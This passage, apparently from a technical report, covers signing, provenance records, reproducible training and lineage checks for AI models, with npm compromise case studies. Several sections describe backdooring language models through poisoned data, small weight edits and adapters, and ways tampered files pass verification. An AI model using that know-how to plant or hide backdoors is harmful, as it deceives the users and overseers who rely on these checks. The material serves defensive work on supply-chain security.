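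The program saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged, so the method works for any format. To verify the model, a user's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), verification succeeds only if every component matches.

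Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix and match the signed files. Someone could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would verify even though the publisher never released the two together. A single hash of the whole folder would prevent this, but users would have to download every file to check any of them. With a manifest, a user who needs only the Safetensors version of a model can check those files and skip the Pickle ones.

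The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but then someone has to keep that key secret for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that connects a new key to that identity. The identity can belong to a person or to an automated training job. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

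Sigstore then enters the signature and certificate in a *transparency log*, a public, append-only list of signing events. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. The log also makes it harder for an employee to release a model secretly in the company's name. The employee can still sign the model, but signing leaves a public entry that the company can find if someone there is watching the log.

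### Changing one character

Suppose that a publisher signs a model with four files. The chat template contains the instruction "Keep answers under 200 words", and someone with access to a mirror changes the 2 to a 9. A user who downloads the model from the mirror would get a result like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
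|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…04ab | 7c1e…04ab | Yes |
| Tokenizer | b35f…9d20 | b35f…9d20 | Yes |
| Configuration | 18a4…c6e7 | 18a4…c6e7 | Yes |
| Chat template | e90b…71c5 | 2d46…b83f | No |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, because nobody has changed the manifest. Verification fails because the template no longer matches its hash, and the user learns which file is different but not which character. If the intruder also puts the new hash in the manifest, all four files match but the signature is no longer valid. The intruder could then sign the new manifest with another key, and only the signer's identity would be wrong.

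Suppose the same person changes the digit an hour before the publisher signs. The signing program hashes the altered template and lists that hash in the manifest. All four files then match the manifest on every user's computer, and the signature is valid. If someone later noticed the change and restored the 2, verification would fail. A Lazarus edit to a few neurons, or a backdoor from poisoned training data, would pass verification in the same way.

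The time of signing therefore matters. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so its signature can't be used to detect changes made earlier in the company's pipeline.

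Someone can sign a model they didn't make. In Red Hat's walkthrough, the reader downloads IBM's Granite model from Hugging Face, signs it with a personal account and verifies it successfully. When the reader then deletes the configuration file, verification correctly fails. The successful check shows that the reader approved those files, but not whether IBM did.

### From "the signature verifies" to "the model is safe"

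It is tempting to reason that the signature verifies, so the model is safe to run. That conclusion needs at least five further premises:

1. Only the intended signer controls the key.
2. The user knows whose signature to expect.
3. The signature covers every file that can change the model's behavior.
4. The computer loads the same bytes that it checked.
5. The signer knew what the model does.

An attacker can get a valid signature without breaking any cryptography. Long-lived keys can leak, though CoSAI's example of this, SolarWinds, is a poor one because the company apparently signed the attackers' code itself. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the danger of a leaked key, but they make security depend more on the signer's login. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with a single stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

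Signing by the hub carries a similar risk. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that a software package uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the account can get valid signatures. Because the hub itself confirms the uploader's identity, an intruder with enough access to the hub might be able to sign as any user. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only if the publisher signs with a key or identity that the hub doesn't control.

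Users also have to know whose signature to expect. The OMS command for verifying Sigstore signatures takes the expected identity and identity provider as inputs. Accepting any valid signature would give little protection, since Mir2k could have signed the malicious models on Hugging Face under that name. The expected identity must also come from a source the attacker can't edit. NVIDIA, for example, has users download its certificate from the same catalog service as the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had saved the earlier certificate could notice.

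A valid signature from the expected signer does not prove that the model is the one requested. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version or a different model from the same signer. If a publisher had replaced a version after discovering a backdoor in it, the old version's signature would still verify. Kliukovkin proposes checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

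*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and settings as code they can edit later. Signing the whole folder with OMS avoids this, but the signature still doesn't cover the system prompt or any adapter a company adds afterward. Some services, including Amazon's Bedrock, accept a chat template under several file names, so an attacker might be able to add a second template without changing any file listed in the manifest. Verification therefore has to reject unlisted files as well as altered ones.

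A file can also change after the check. Kliukovkin studied KServe, an open-source system for running models on many servers. In its usual setup, a startup program downloads the model to a disk area that other programs on the same server may share. Even if the startup program verified the files, another program sharing that area could alter them before the model server loaded them. If only the model server restarts, the startup program doesn't run again, so the server would load the files without a new check.

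CoSAI advises verifying a model just before loading it into memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that this still leaves a small gap. The main processor (CPU) usually checks the files, but the graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, so an attacker with access to the GPU's memory could change the weights between the check and the run.

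Better engineering can make these four premises mostly true, but not the fifth. A developer that trained on poisoned web text or fine-tuned somebody else's poisoned checkpoint doesn't know about the backdoor and will sign the model in good faith. An executive who ordered a hidden change would knowingly approve the model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and suggests that signers add claims such as a benchmark score. A signature makes such a claim hard to alter, but a good score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

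Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues that a recorded hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, whereas signing and related tools can show whether it was ever the right file. For ordinary software, that is often enough, because the right file is the one the developer meant to release. With a model, the developer may release the intended file and still be wrong about what it does. If the first four premises hold, the user knows that a certain publisher approved the files now running. This would stop an intruder at a mirror from substituting other files, but to know whether the model is safe, the user has to rely on the publisher's testing or do some of their own.

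### Quantized copies and adapters

Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its weight file, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI says that whoever makes the new version must sign it.

jondale could sign the quantized copy of Olmo, for instance, and users could then check that a mirror had the same file jondale uploaded. This wouldn't establish that the file came from Ai2's weights with only the two disclosed edits to the template. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, make the general point that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as an honest one. Only repeating the conversion can connect the copy to the original.

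Ai2 could also make and sign quantized copies itself. Users would then need to trust only one party, but would be limited to the sizes and formats Ai2 offered.

When someone adds an adapter to a model, the base model's signature still verifies, and so does the adapter's if its author signed it, but it's possible that neither signer tested the two together. Spoczynski and Melara argue that verification should cover both parts and preserve the link between them.

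An adapter's author can create this link by putting the base model's hash in the adapter's signed settings. Software that checked the hash would refuse to load the adapter onto a different version. The link shows that the parts belong together, but they could still be harmful, because a malicious adapter's author could create the same link. A company that has tested a combination can sign one manifest for the base model, adapter, chat template and system prompt, and its servers can then check that they are running what it tested. Merging the adapter into the base model would again produce a new weight file that needs its own signature.

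### The cost of checking a large model

To verify a model, a computer has to read and hash every byte. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion weights. Spoczynski and Melara estimate several minutes for a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching a terabyte. Those estimates may be too high, because the same paper gives 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute for 100 GB.

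Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, speeds this up by hashing the weights on the GPU. It splits them into small blocks, hashes many blocks at once, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. The paper's headline speedup of up to 269 times over a CPU is for a hash function called SHA-3. For the more common SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. A data center GPU, the A100, reached 52 times.

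Sentry hashes the weights after they have reached the GPU's memory, which closes most of the gap between checking and loading. It doesn't check the chat template or configuration, so those would need an ordinary check. Sentry's Merkle tree gives a different hash from running SHA-256 over the whole file, so the publisher would have to sign the Merkle tree's hash too.

A GPU may not be necessary for checking a model as it arrives. Kliukovkin timed the delivery of 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights:

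| Method | Time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 37 minutes | – |
| Hashing during the download | 37 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| Hashing after the download | 57 minutes | 53.4% |

The slow method took an extra 20 minutes. Reading 140 GB again at the test disk's maximum speed would take about 18 minutes, so nearly all the delay came from the disk rather than hashing. Hashing during the download avoids the second read. These times don't include checking the signature on the manifest, but Kliukovkin expects that check to take no longer for larger models.

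On these figures, the overhead of hashing is a weak reason not to check a model when it arrives. But hashing during the download leaves the most time for someone to change the files before the server loads them. A company that wants to check again at every start would gain more from hashing on the GPU, because the weights have to go there anyway.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. It says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, but its guide to its secure development practices describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. Signed models have a badge on their pages.

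Customers still have to check the signatures themselves. NVIDIA's NIM software, which packages models with the programs that run them, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums (hashes or similar fingerprints). NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure: the user finds the right version, downloads the model, signature and certificate, and runs a command. In its example, the model is Meta's Llama 3.1 and the certificate is NVIDIA's. A successful check therefore shows that NVIDIA published this copy, not that the copy matches Meta's release.

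Other hubs have done less. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work there as a prototype and an experiment. Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into hubs' upload systems and model-training software, so that developers wouldn't have to do anything extra. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned integration with Hugging Face only as a future possibility. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* still described signing of complete releases as rare on open hubs. Meta, Microsoft and IBM also contributed to the OMS effort, but that doesn't mean they sign their own models.

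The programs that run models generally don't require signatures either. In July 2026 Kliukovkin wrote that enforcement during download "remains manual". Red Hat distributes a tool that adds a verification step to model servers, but only to those an administrator has marked for it. Kliukovkin has proposed building verification into KServe, with one mode that only warns about a failed check and another that stops the model from starting. The proposal was still under review.

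The stricter mode would also block a model that has no signature. This is necessary because an attacker who can replace a model can usually delete the signature file beside it. However, most models on open hubs apparently were never signed, so a user who finds no signature can't tell whether somebody removed it. A company that rejected every unsigned model would have to do without many popular ones.

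Without waiting for the model hubs, a company's security team can review a model, sign the approved folder with the company's own key, and set the company's servers to refuse anything else. The signature would reveal any later change, but not a backdoor the reviewers missed.

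## What a provenance record proves

Users need a *provenance record* to check that jondale's quantized copy of Olmo came from Ai2's weights, because a signature on the copy can't show that. A provenance record, which security engineers also call an *attestation*, is a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs somebody made a file.

CoSAI gives an integrity claim the form "identity A attests that model X has this hash" and a provenance claim the form "identity A attests that process P made model X from inputs I". Both are only as reliable as A, so CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature, and to trust the signer less if a claim turns out to be false. The risk of losing trust gives a company like NVIDIA a reason to be accurate, but it has little effect on someone like Mir2k, who can open a new account.

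A provenance record is more convincing if it comes from someone other than the person who made the file. For ordinary software, the service that ran the build can produce the record.

### The SLSA build levels

The best-known standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF project. SLSA's Build track defines four levels, which depend mostly on the *build platform*, the service that runs the build and writes the record.

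| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

At Level 1, a developer can invent the record. At Level 2, a developer who wants a false record has to attack or trick the platform, which may be easy, according to SLSA. Level 3 is meant to make this too difficult for most attackers. It covers the stage at which intruders apparently added their code to SolarWinds' Orion.

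Users also have to check that the signer has the right to sign for the platform. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign records for its own build service but not for Google's.

### A complete record for a fine-tuned model

Suppose that a company fine-tunes Olmo 3 7B Instruct on its help desk conversations, using a cloud provider's training service. SLSA designed its record format for software, but the format has room for everything that matters here:

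| Entry | What it would contain | SLSA field |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The hash of every file in the copy of Olmo that the company started from | Resolved dependencies |
| Datasets | The hash of each dataset, after any filtering | Resolved dependencies |
| Training code | The code's address and exact version, and the hashes of the libraries it used | External parameters; resolved dependencies |
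| Configuration | Learning rate, number of steps, order of the examples, random seed | External parameters |
| Machine identity | The training service, the run's number, its start and end times | Builder; metadata |
| Output | The hash of every file in the new model, including the chat template | Subject |

The training service would state, in effect, "We started from this exact copy of Olmo, ran this version of this program with these settings on these datasets, and got files with these hashes." The service signs the statement, so the company can't quietly change it later.

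With such a record, a user could find out whether the company had started from a stranger's altered copy of Olmo, because that copy's hash would not match the hash of Ai2's original.

The main weakness of a provenance record is that it may not list all the training data. At Level 3, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters, the settings that the platform's customer controls, but only a best effort at listing dependencies, the files that the build fetches. For a model, those files include the training data, which determine much of its behavior. A training program could download a few extra examples partway through without the record showing them, and Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in an adapter. The training service could prevent this by cutting the program off from the internet and letting it read only the listed datasets.

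Even a complete list wouldn't reveal the 25 examples if they were already in a listed dataset.

### The TanStack compromise

A provenance record can be accurate and still mislead people, as an attack on ordinary software showed in May 2026. TanStack, an open-source project, makes tools for building websites and distributes them through npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages on May 11, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Once installed, a malicious version searched the computer for credentials for cloud services and code repositories, and tried to spread by publishing infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained.

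The attacker got malicious code to run inside TanStack's own release pipeline and published the packages from there, without stealing anyone's npm password or changing the project's release instructions. Every malicious version therefore came with a valid SLSA record.

SLSA (2026) later found that those records correctly identified the builder (a machine hosted by GitHub), the repository (TanStack's router project) and the workflow (the project's release workflow, on its main branch). A user who compared all three with the record of an earlier, legitimate release would have found nothing unusual.

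Such a record showed only that the package came out of a run of TanStack's release pipeline. Users would naturally conclude from it that the package contained only TanStack's code, which was false. The record also didn't show that the run had failed. TanStack's tests failed in both runs, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code published the packages anyway.

The security company StepSecurity described the records as SLSA Level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA replies that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack by isolating builds from each other. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument follows from requirements it had already published. A record identifies the build platform, but users have to find out for themselves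 what level that platform meets, and ordinary users will probably get this wrong if a security company can.

Even at Level 3, users still have to trust someone. On GitHub, a project currently reaches that level by running its builds through a shared workflow it did not write, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher. Its postmortem gives the delay as about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report at around 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Such an alert is a sensible precaution, but it would have worked only because the attacker carelessly broke the tests. TanStack says that an attacker who hadn't broken them could have gone on publishing unnoticed for hours longer.

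Withdrawing the packages was also slow, because npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install the malicious versions in the meantime. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

### Later attacks with valid records

It happened again three weeks later, on June 1, when an attacker compromised at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42. SANS Internet Storm Center reported roughly 90 or more malicious versions. The attacker had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to bypass code review. The provenance records were again valid, because Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages.

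BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* adds that the attacker released the packages from short-lived branches (separate lines of changes to the code) and never touched the protected main branch. The two attacks therefore need different defenses. The table's Red Hat column is partly inference from these accounts.

| Check or control | TanStack, May 11 | Red Hat, June 1 |
|---|---|---|
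| Valid signature on the record | Passed | Passed |
| Expected repository | Passed | Passed |
| Release comes from the main branch | Passed | Should have failed |
| Signed evidence that someone reviewed the code | Probably passed | Should have failed |
| Level 3 build platform | Would have blocked the attack | Probably no help by itself |

A Level 3 platform faithfully builds whatever source code it receives, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can change that code. SLSA has separate requirements for source code, which cover reviews and the identities of the people who made each change. A user who wants protection against attacks on both the source code and the build would need both kinds of evidence, and software that rejects a package if either is missing.

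The attacks continued after June. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes one more compromised package in September, bringing the total to at least four such attacks in just over four months.

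The records are still useful. An impostor who uploads a fake TanStack package from their own computer can't produce a record from TanStack's pipeline, so users who require one are safe from that attack. The records also helped investigators narrow the cause to the pipeline rather than a stolen npm password.

### From software builds to training runs

A short fine-tuning job is much like a software build. It starts from fixed files, runs a program for a few hours and produces new files. Pre-training a large model differs in several ways that make it harder to record accurately.

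One difference is length. SLSA treats a build as a single process whose inputs are settled at the start. Olmo 3 7B Instruct went through six phases of training, each with its own data. The natural solution is one record for each phase, linked by hashes so that the output of phase $k$ is the base model of phase $k+1$:

$$H(\text{output}_k) = H(\text{base}_{k+1})$$

If someone altered a checkpoint between two phases, the hashes would not match. However, a user would have to check six records, plus another for each later fine-tuning or quantization. For software, SLSA lets a trusted verifier check all the records and sign a single summary of the result. This saves the user work, but the user then has to trust the verifier.

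Engineers may also stop a long run when something goes wrong, change a setting and resume from an earlier checkpoint. An accurate record would treat each restart as a new step and include the change and who made it. Level 3 is stricter, since it requires the record to cover every way of influencing a build. Letting engineers log in to the training machines and edit files would break that rule. A company could probably accept this restriction for a routine fine-tuning job, but much less easily for an experimental run that lasts weeks.

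Some training data doesn't exist until training is under way. When a model is trained on scored tasks, it learns from answers it has just generated, so nobody can hash them in advance. The record would need to include the tasks, the program that scores them and, ideally, a log of the answers.

The hashing, at least, is manageable even with many data sources. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each document separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for weights. The single hash at the top represents the whole collection. The proposal is a draft from one company, not an adopted standard, and it was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

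Sharif's method also helps with secret datasets. A company can publish the top hash without revealing any of the documents. If it later needs to prove that a certain document was in the collection, it reveals that document and one hash from each level of the tree. For Olmo's 9.7 billion web documents, the proof would need

$$\lceil \log_2(9.7 \times 10^9) \rceil = 34$$

hashes. At 32 bytes each, they come to about one kilobyte.

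People worried about poisoning usually want to know that something was *not* in the data, and this kind of tree doesn't provide a short proof of that. If someone suspected that DeepSeek had trained on Pliny's repositories, DeepSeek would have to show an auditor the full list of documents to prove that they were absent. Sharif's record also has a field for the number of documents that a poison screening flagged. A zero there could mean that the data were clean or that the screening missed the poison.

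For quantized copies, Sharif proposes recording the hashes of the original and the copy, the conversion tool, and the largest rounding error in each layer. Users could then reject a copy whose weights had changed too much. This check would probably catch a Lazarus edit made during the conversion, because that edit changes a few neurons by large amounts. It would not catch a backdoor that ordinary quantization activates, because the rounding errors would be normal and the record accurate.

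The biggest difference may be who runs the platform. TanStack's builds run on GitHub's machines, and GitHub has no obvious reason to lie about them. A large AI developer may train on a system that its own staff control. Under SLSA, users must trust the people who operate a platform. If the developer operates it, the record can protect the company from a dishonest employee who lacks control of the system. But it gives customers no independent evidence against a chief executive who orders a hidden change, because the company writes the record.

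### AI bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models and datasets. A list for jondale's copy of Olmo might contain Ai2's model as the parent, llama.cpp as the conversion tool and the two edits to the chat template.

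Anyone could write the same list and attach it to a different file. If the list is unsigned, anyone who handles it before it reaches the user could also change it. Sharif writes that both formats document a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification of it. A signature would show who wrote the list, but not that the list is true. A record from a training or conversion service is better evidence, because the service observed the process.

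Bills of materials are more useful as inventories than as evidence. Suppose a company runs forty AI systems and learns that an adapter has a backdoor. If it has a bill of materials for each system, it can search for the adapter's hash and find the affected systems in minutes instead of asking forty teams. An unsigned list is good enough for this purpose if the company wrote it itself and did so honestly.

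The search finds only what people have listed, though, and many models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. A company that used one could copy everything on the model's page into a bill of materials and still not know which parent the model came from.

### Inferring a model's parent

When no record exists, an investigator can try to identify a model's parent, for example by comparing the model's weights with those of possible parents. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay close to those of its base. Two models trained separately from different random starting points don't have similar weights, even if they behave alike.

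The other approach compares outputs, and it also works for a model behind a chat service. The investigator gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next word. If their outputs match much more often than those of unrelated models, one model probably descends from the other, or both descend from a common ancestor.

Comparing weights and comparing outputs can give different answers about a distilled model's origin, because its weights resemble those of the model it started from, while its outputs may resemble its teacher's. An investigator who compared only weights would miss a teacher that had passed on a backdoor.

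Small error rates can cause large problems when someone searches a whole hub. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that a test recognizes 90 percent of true descendants and wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated models. If 50 of the 10,000 models on a hub descend from a compromised base, the test finds 45 of them and misses 5. It also flags about 100 unrelated models:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.9}{50 \times 0.9 + 9{,}950 \times 0.01} \approx 31\%$$

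Fewer than a third of the flagged models would really be descendants. Across Hugging Face's public models, which number about 3.3 million, the same test would produce roughly 33,000 false matches. Hugging Face could use such a test to choose which models to examine more closely, but a match alone would hardly justify deleting a model.

A correct match doesn't show whether a model is safe, either. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002 percent). The edit took under six minutes. On eight test prompts without the trigger, the altered model's most likely next token was the same as the original's at every position checked.

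Tanveer also measured how far the predictions moved and found an average KL divergence of 0.000015. Two copies of the older model GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds, differed by 0.0566, almost 3,800 times as much. Eight prompts is a small sample, and the comparison is between different models. Still, either kind of lineage test would almost certainly identify Phi-2 as the parent, which would be correct even though the model has a backdoor.

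A record showing that a model descends from a compromised base does not prove that the model is harmful, since merging or further training sometimes removes a backdoor. Such ancestry is still a reason to test the model, or to test it sooner. More generally, Tanveer says that signatures and lineage tools address a different question from an audit of a model's behavior.

### Official guidance and legal requirements

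NCSC-NZ and agencies in seven other countries jointly advise organizations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documentation, for the systems they use. They recommend choosing models whose documentation lists their training data sources and known limitations. Organizations should check models with hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the versions they have verified, tested and approved. They should also test each new version before using it, much as KIberblick advised after the Mir2k attack.

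A history of every change to a dataset since its creation would help if someone tampered with a clean dataset, but much less if the documents were poisoned from the start. The evidence doesn't justify the guidance's more optimistic claim that such a history will allow organizations to identify poisoned data early. The guidance doesn't rely on provenance alone, however, and also recommends testing models and monitoring their outputs.

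The guidance is not binding, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they selected it. They must give this documentation to regulators on request and publish a summary of the training content.

Unlike a provenance record, the documentation the Act requires doesn't have to carry a signature or a hash linking it to a particular set of weights, so a company can't use it to check that the model it downloaded came from the training described. Sharif lists articles of the Act that signed records could help companies comply with, but the Act doesn't require companies to use them. The Act also exempts many open-source developers from keeping the technical documentation, though not from publishing the summary. The exemption doesn't apply to the most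 capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but it covers many of the models on open hubs, where altered copies uploaded by strangers are most common.

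## Reproducing a model to check how it was made

A provenance record is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. Someone who doesn't want to rely on the writer can repeat the recorded steps and see whether they produce the same files. Software developers have done this for years. It already works for some short steps in making an AI model, such as quantization, but repeating the pre-training of a large model is far harder.

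### Reproducible builds in software

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and the same versions of the tools gets exactly the same bytes. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) describes how this protects users. Several independent parties build the program and publish the hash of the result, and users compare those hashes with the hash of the copy they downloaded.

Comparing two builds would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a second build on an uninfected machine would have given different bytes. SolarWinds would have had to run that build itself or give its source code to someone else.

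Liu and Tsai report that more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, come out identical in continuous rebuild tests. But *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) points out that outsiders must also be able to find out which source code, tools and settings the publisher used. Independent verifiers then have to do the rebuilding, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few exist.

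Rebuilding can also fail to reveal tampering if everyone uses the same compromised tool. A compiler turns source code into a finished program, and is itself a compiled program. In the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it inserted a backdoor. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted both additions into the new compiler. The attacker could then delete the malicious source code, and the attack would continue. If independent rebuilders all used this compiler, their hashes would match even though every copy contained the backdoor.

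David A. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a way to detect this. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s_A$ its source code and $T$ an unrelated compiler. If $C(s)$ is the program that compiler $C$ makes from source code $s$, the checker computes

$$X = T(s_A), \qquad Y = X(s_A)$$

and compares $Y$ with $A$. The bytes of $X$ will differ from those of $A$, because two compilers translate the same code differently. But if both are honest translations of $s_A$, they do the same thing, so each should turn $s_A$ into the same bytes. Since developers normally build $A$ by having it compile its own source code, $Y$ should then equal $A$. A hidden addition that is in $A$ but not in $s_A$ would make them differ.

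Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. The method assumes that $T$ does not contain the same attack and that compilation is repeatable. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to check it for malicious behavior.

Model training has a similar weakness. Ai2 used Qwen3 to rewrite some of Olmo's training text, so anyone who repeated the process with the same copy of Qwen3 would reproduce any quirk it had introduced. Wheeler's remedy doesn't work here because a different model would word the text differently, so the resulting weights wouldn't match even if neither model had been tampered with.

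### Why training rarely repeats exactly

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, this gives

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and the error remains in the total. In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

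A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from one run to the next, even on the same machine. Thinking Machines Lab says that current language models mostly avoid this. The main exception is the backward pass through the attention layers, the part of training that works out how to adjust those layers' weights.

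Different hardware causes a separate problem, because processors with different numbers of cores split up the same sum differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Each type of GPU produced the same weights every time, but the weights differed between types. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

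Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the training examples altered the final model much more than changing the GPU did. That order is easy to reproduce if the developer records the random seed. Controlling the order of every addition is harder because it requires rewriting the software that does the arithmetic.

### The cost of exact repetition

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has done this for a leading model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that produces bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training, later training and inference (generating answers), with what DeepSeek calls "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted this mainly for debugging, but it also makes audits easier. An outsider would still need the same software, compatible hardware and the training data.

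Other measurements suggest that the slowdown depends on the part of the model. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that fixing the order of addition can slow the backward pass through attention by up to 37.9 percent, while most other operations slow down little. Their improved scheduling made the repeatable backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as it was before. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, gives an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a whole training run of a seven-billion-weight Llama model on eight GPUs.

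Larger models are harder to reproduce because developers often split single layers across several GPUs, which must then add up their partial results. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, settings that make this step repeatable can cut communication speed between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. They propose custom software to avoid the slowdown.

Making inference repeatable has slowed it down. A server handles many requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides the sums, which can change the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early fix reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and that later engineering cut the loss to about 34 percent. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed all eleven requests on the server, lowering total throughput by 56 percent. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel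 Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also obtained identical results on different numbers of GPUs, which would help an auditor who has fewer GPUs than the developer.

### Checking samples of a training run

A full rerun takes about as much computation as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data was used between them. A verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts the run if each result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint. In a later version, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 5 percent of the training took the verifier 6.1 percent of the original training time. The trainer's main burden is storage. Srivastava and colleagues report that one saved copy of even the small model GPT-2 takes 2.78 GB.

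The method is vulnerable because it must accept results that are only "close enough", since honest reruns also differ slightly. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) exploited this in attacks on image classifiers, using forged checkpoints that stayed within the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented further forgeries that took less computation than honest training. It also argued that proving such a scheme secure would require solving open problems in learning theory. If training were exactly repeatable, the check would need no tolerance, and this type of forgery would fail.

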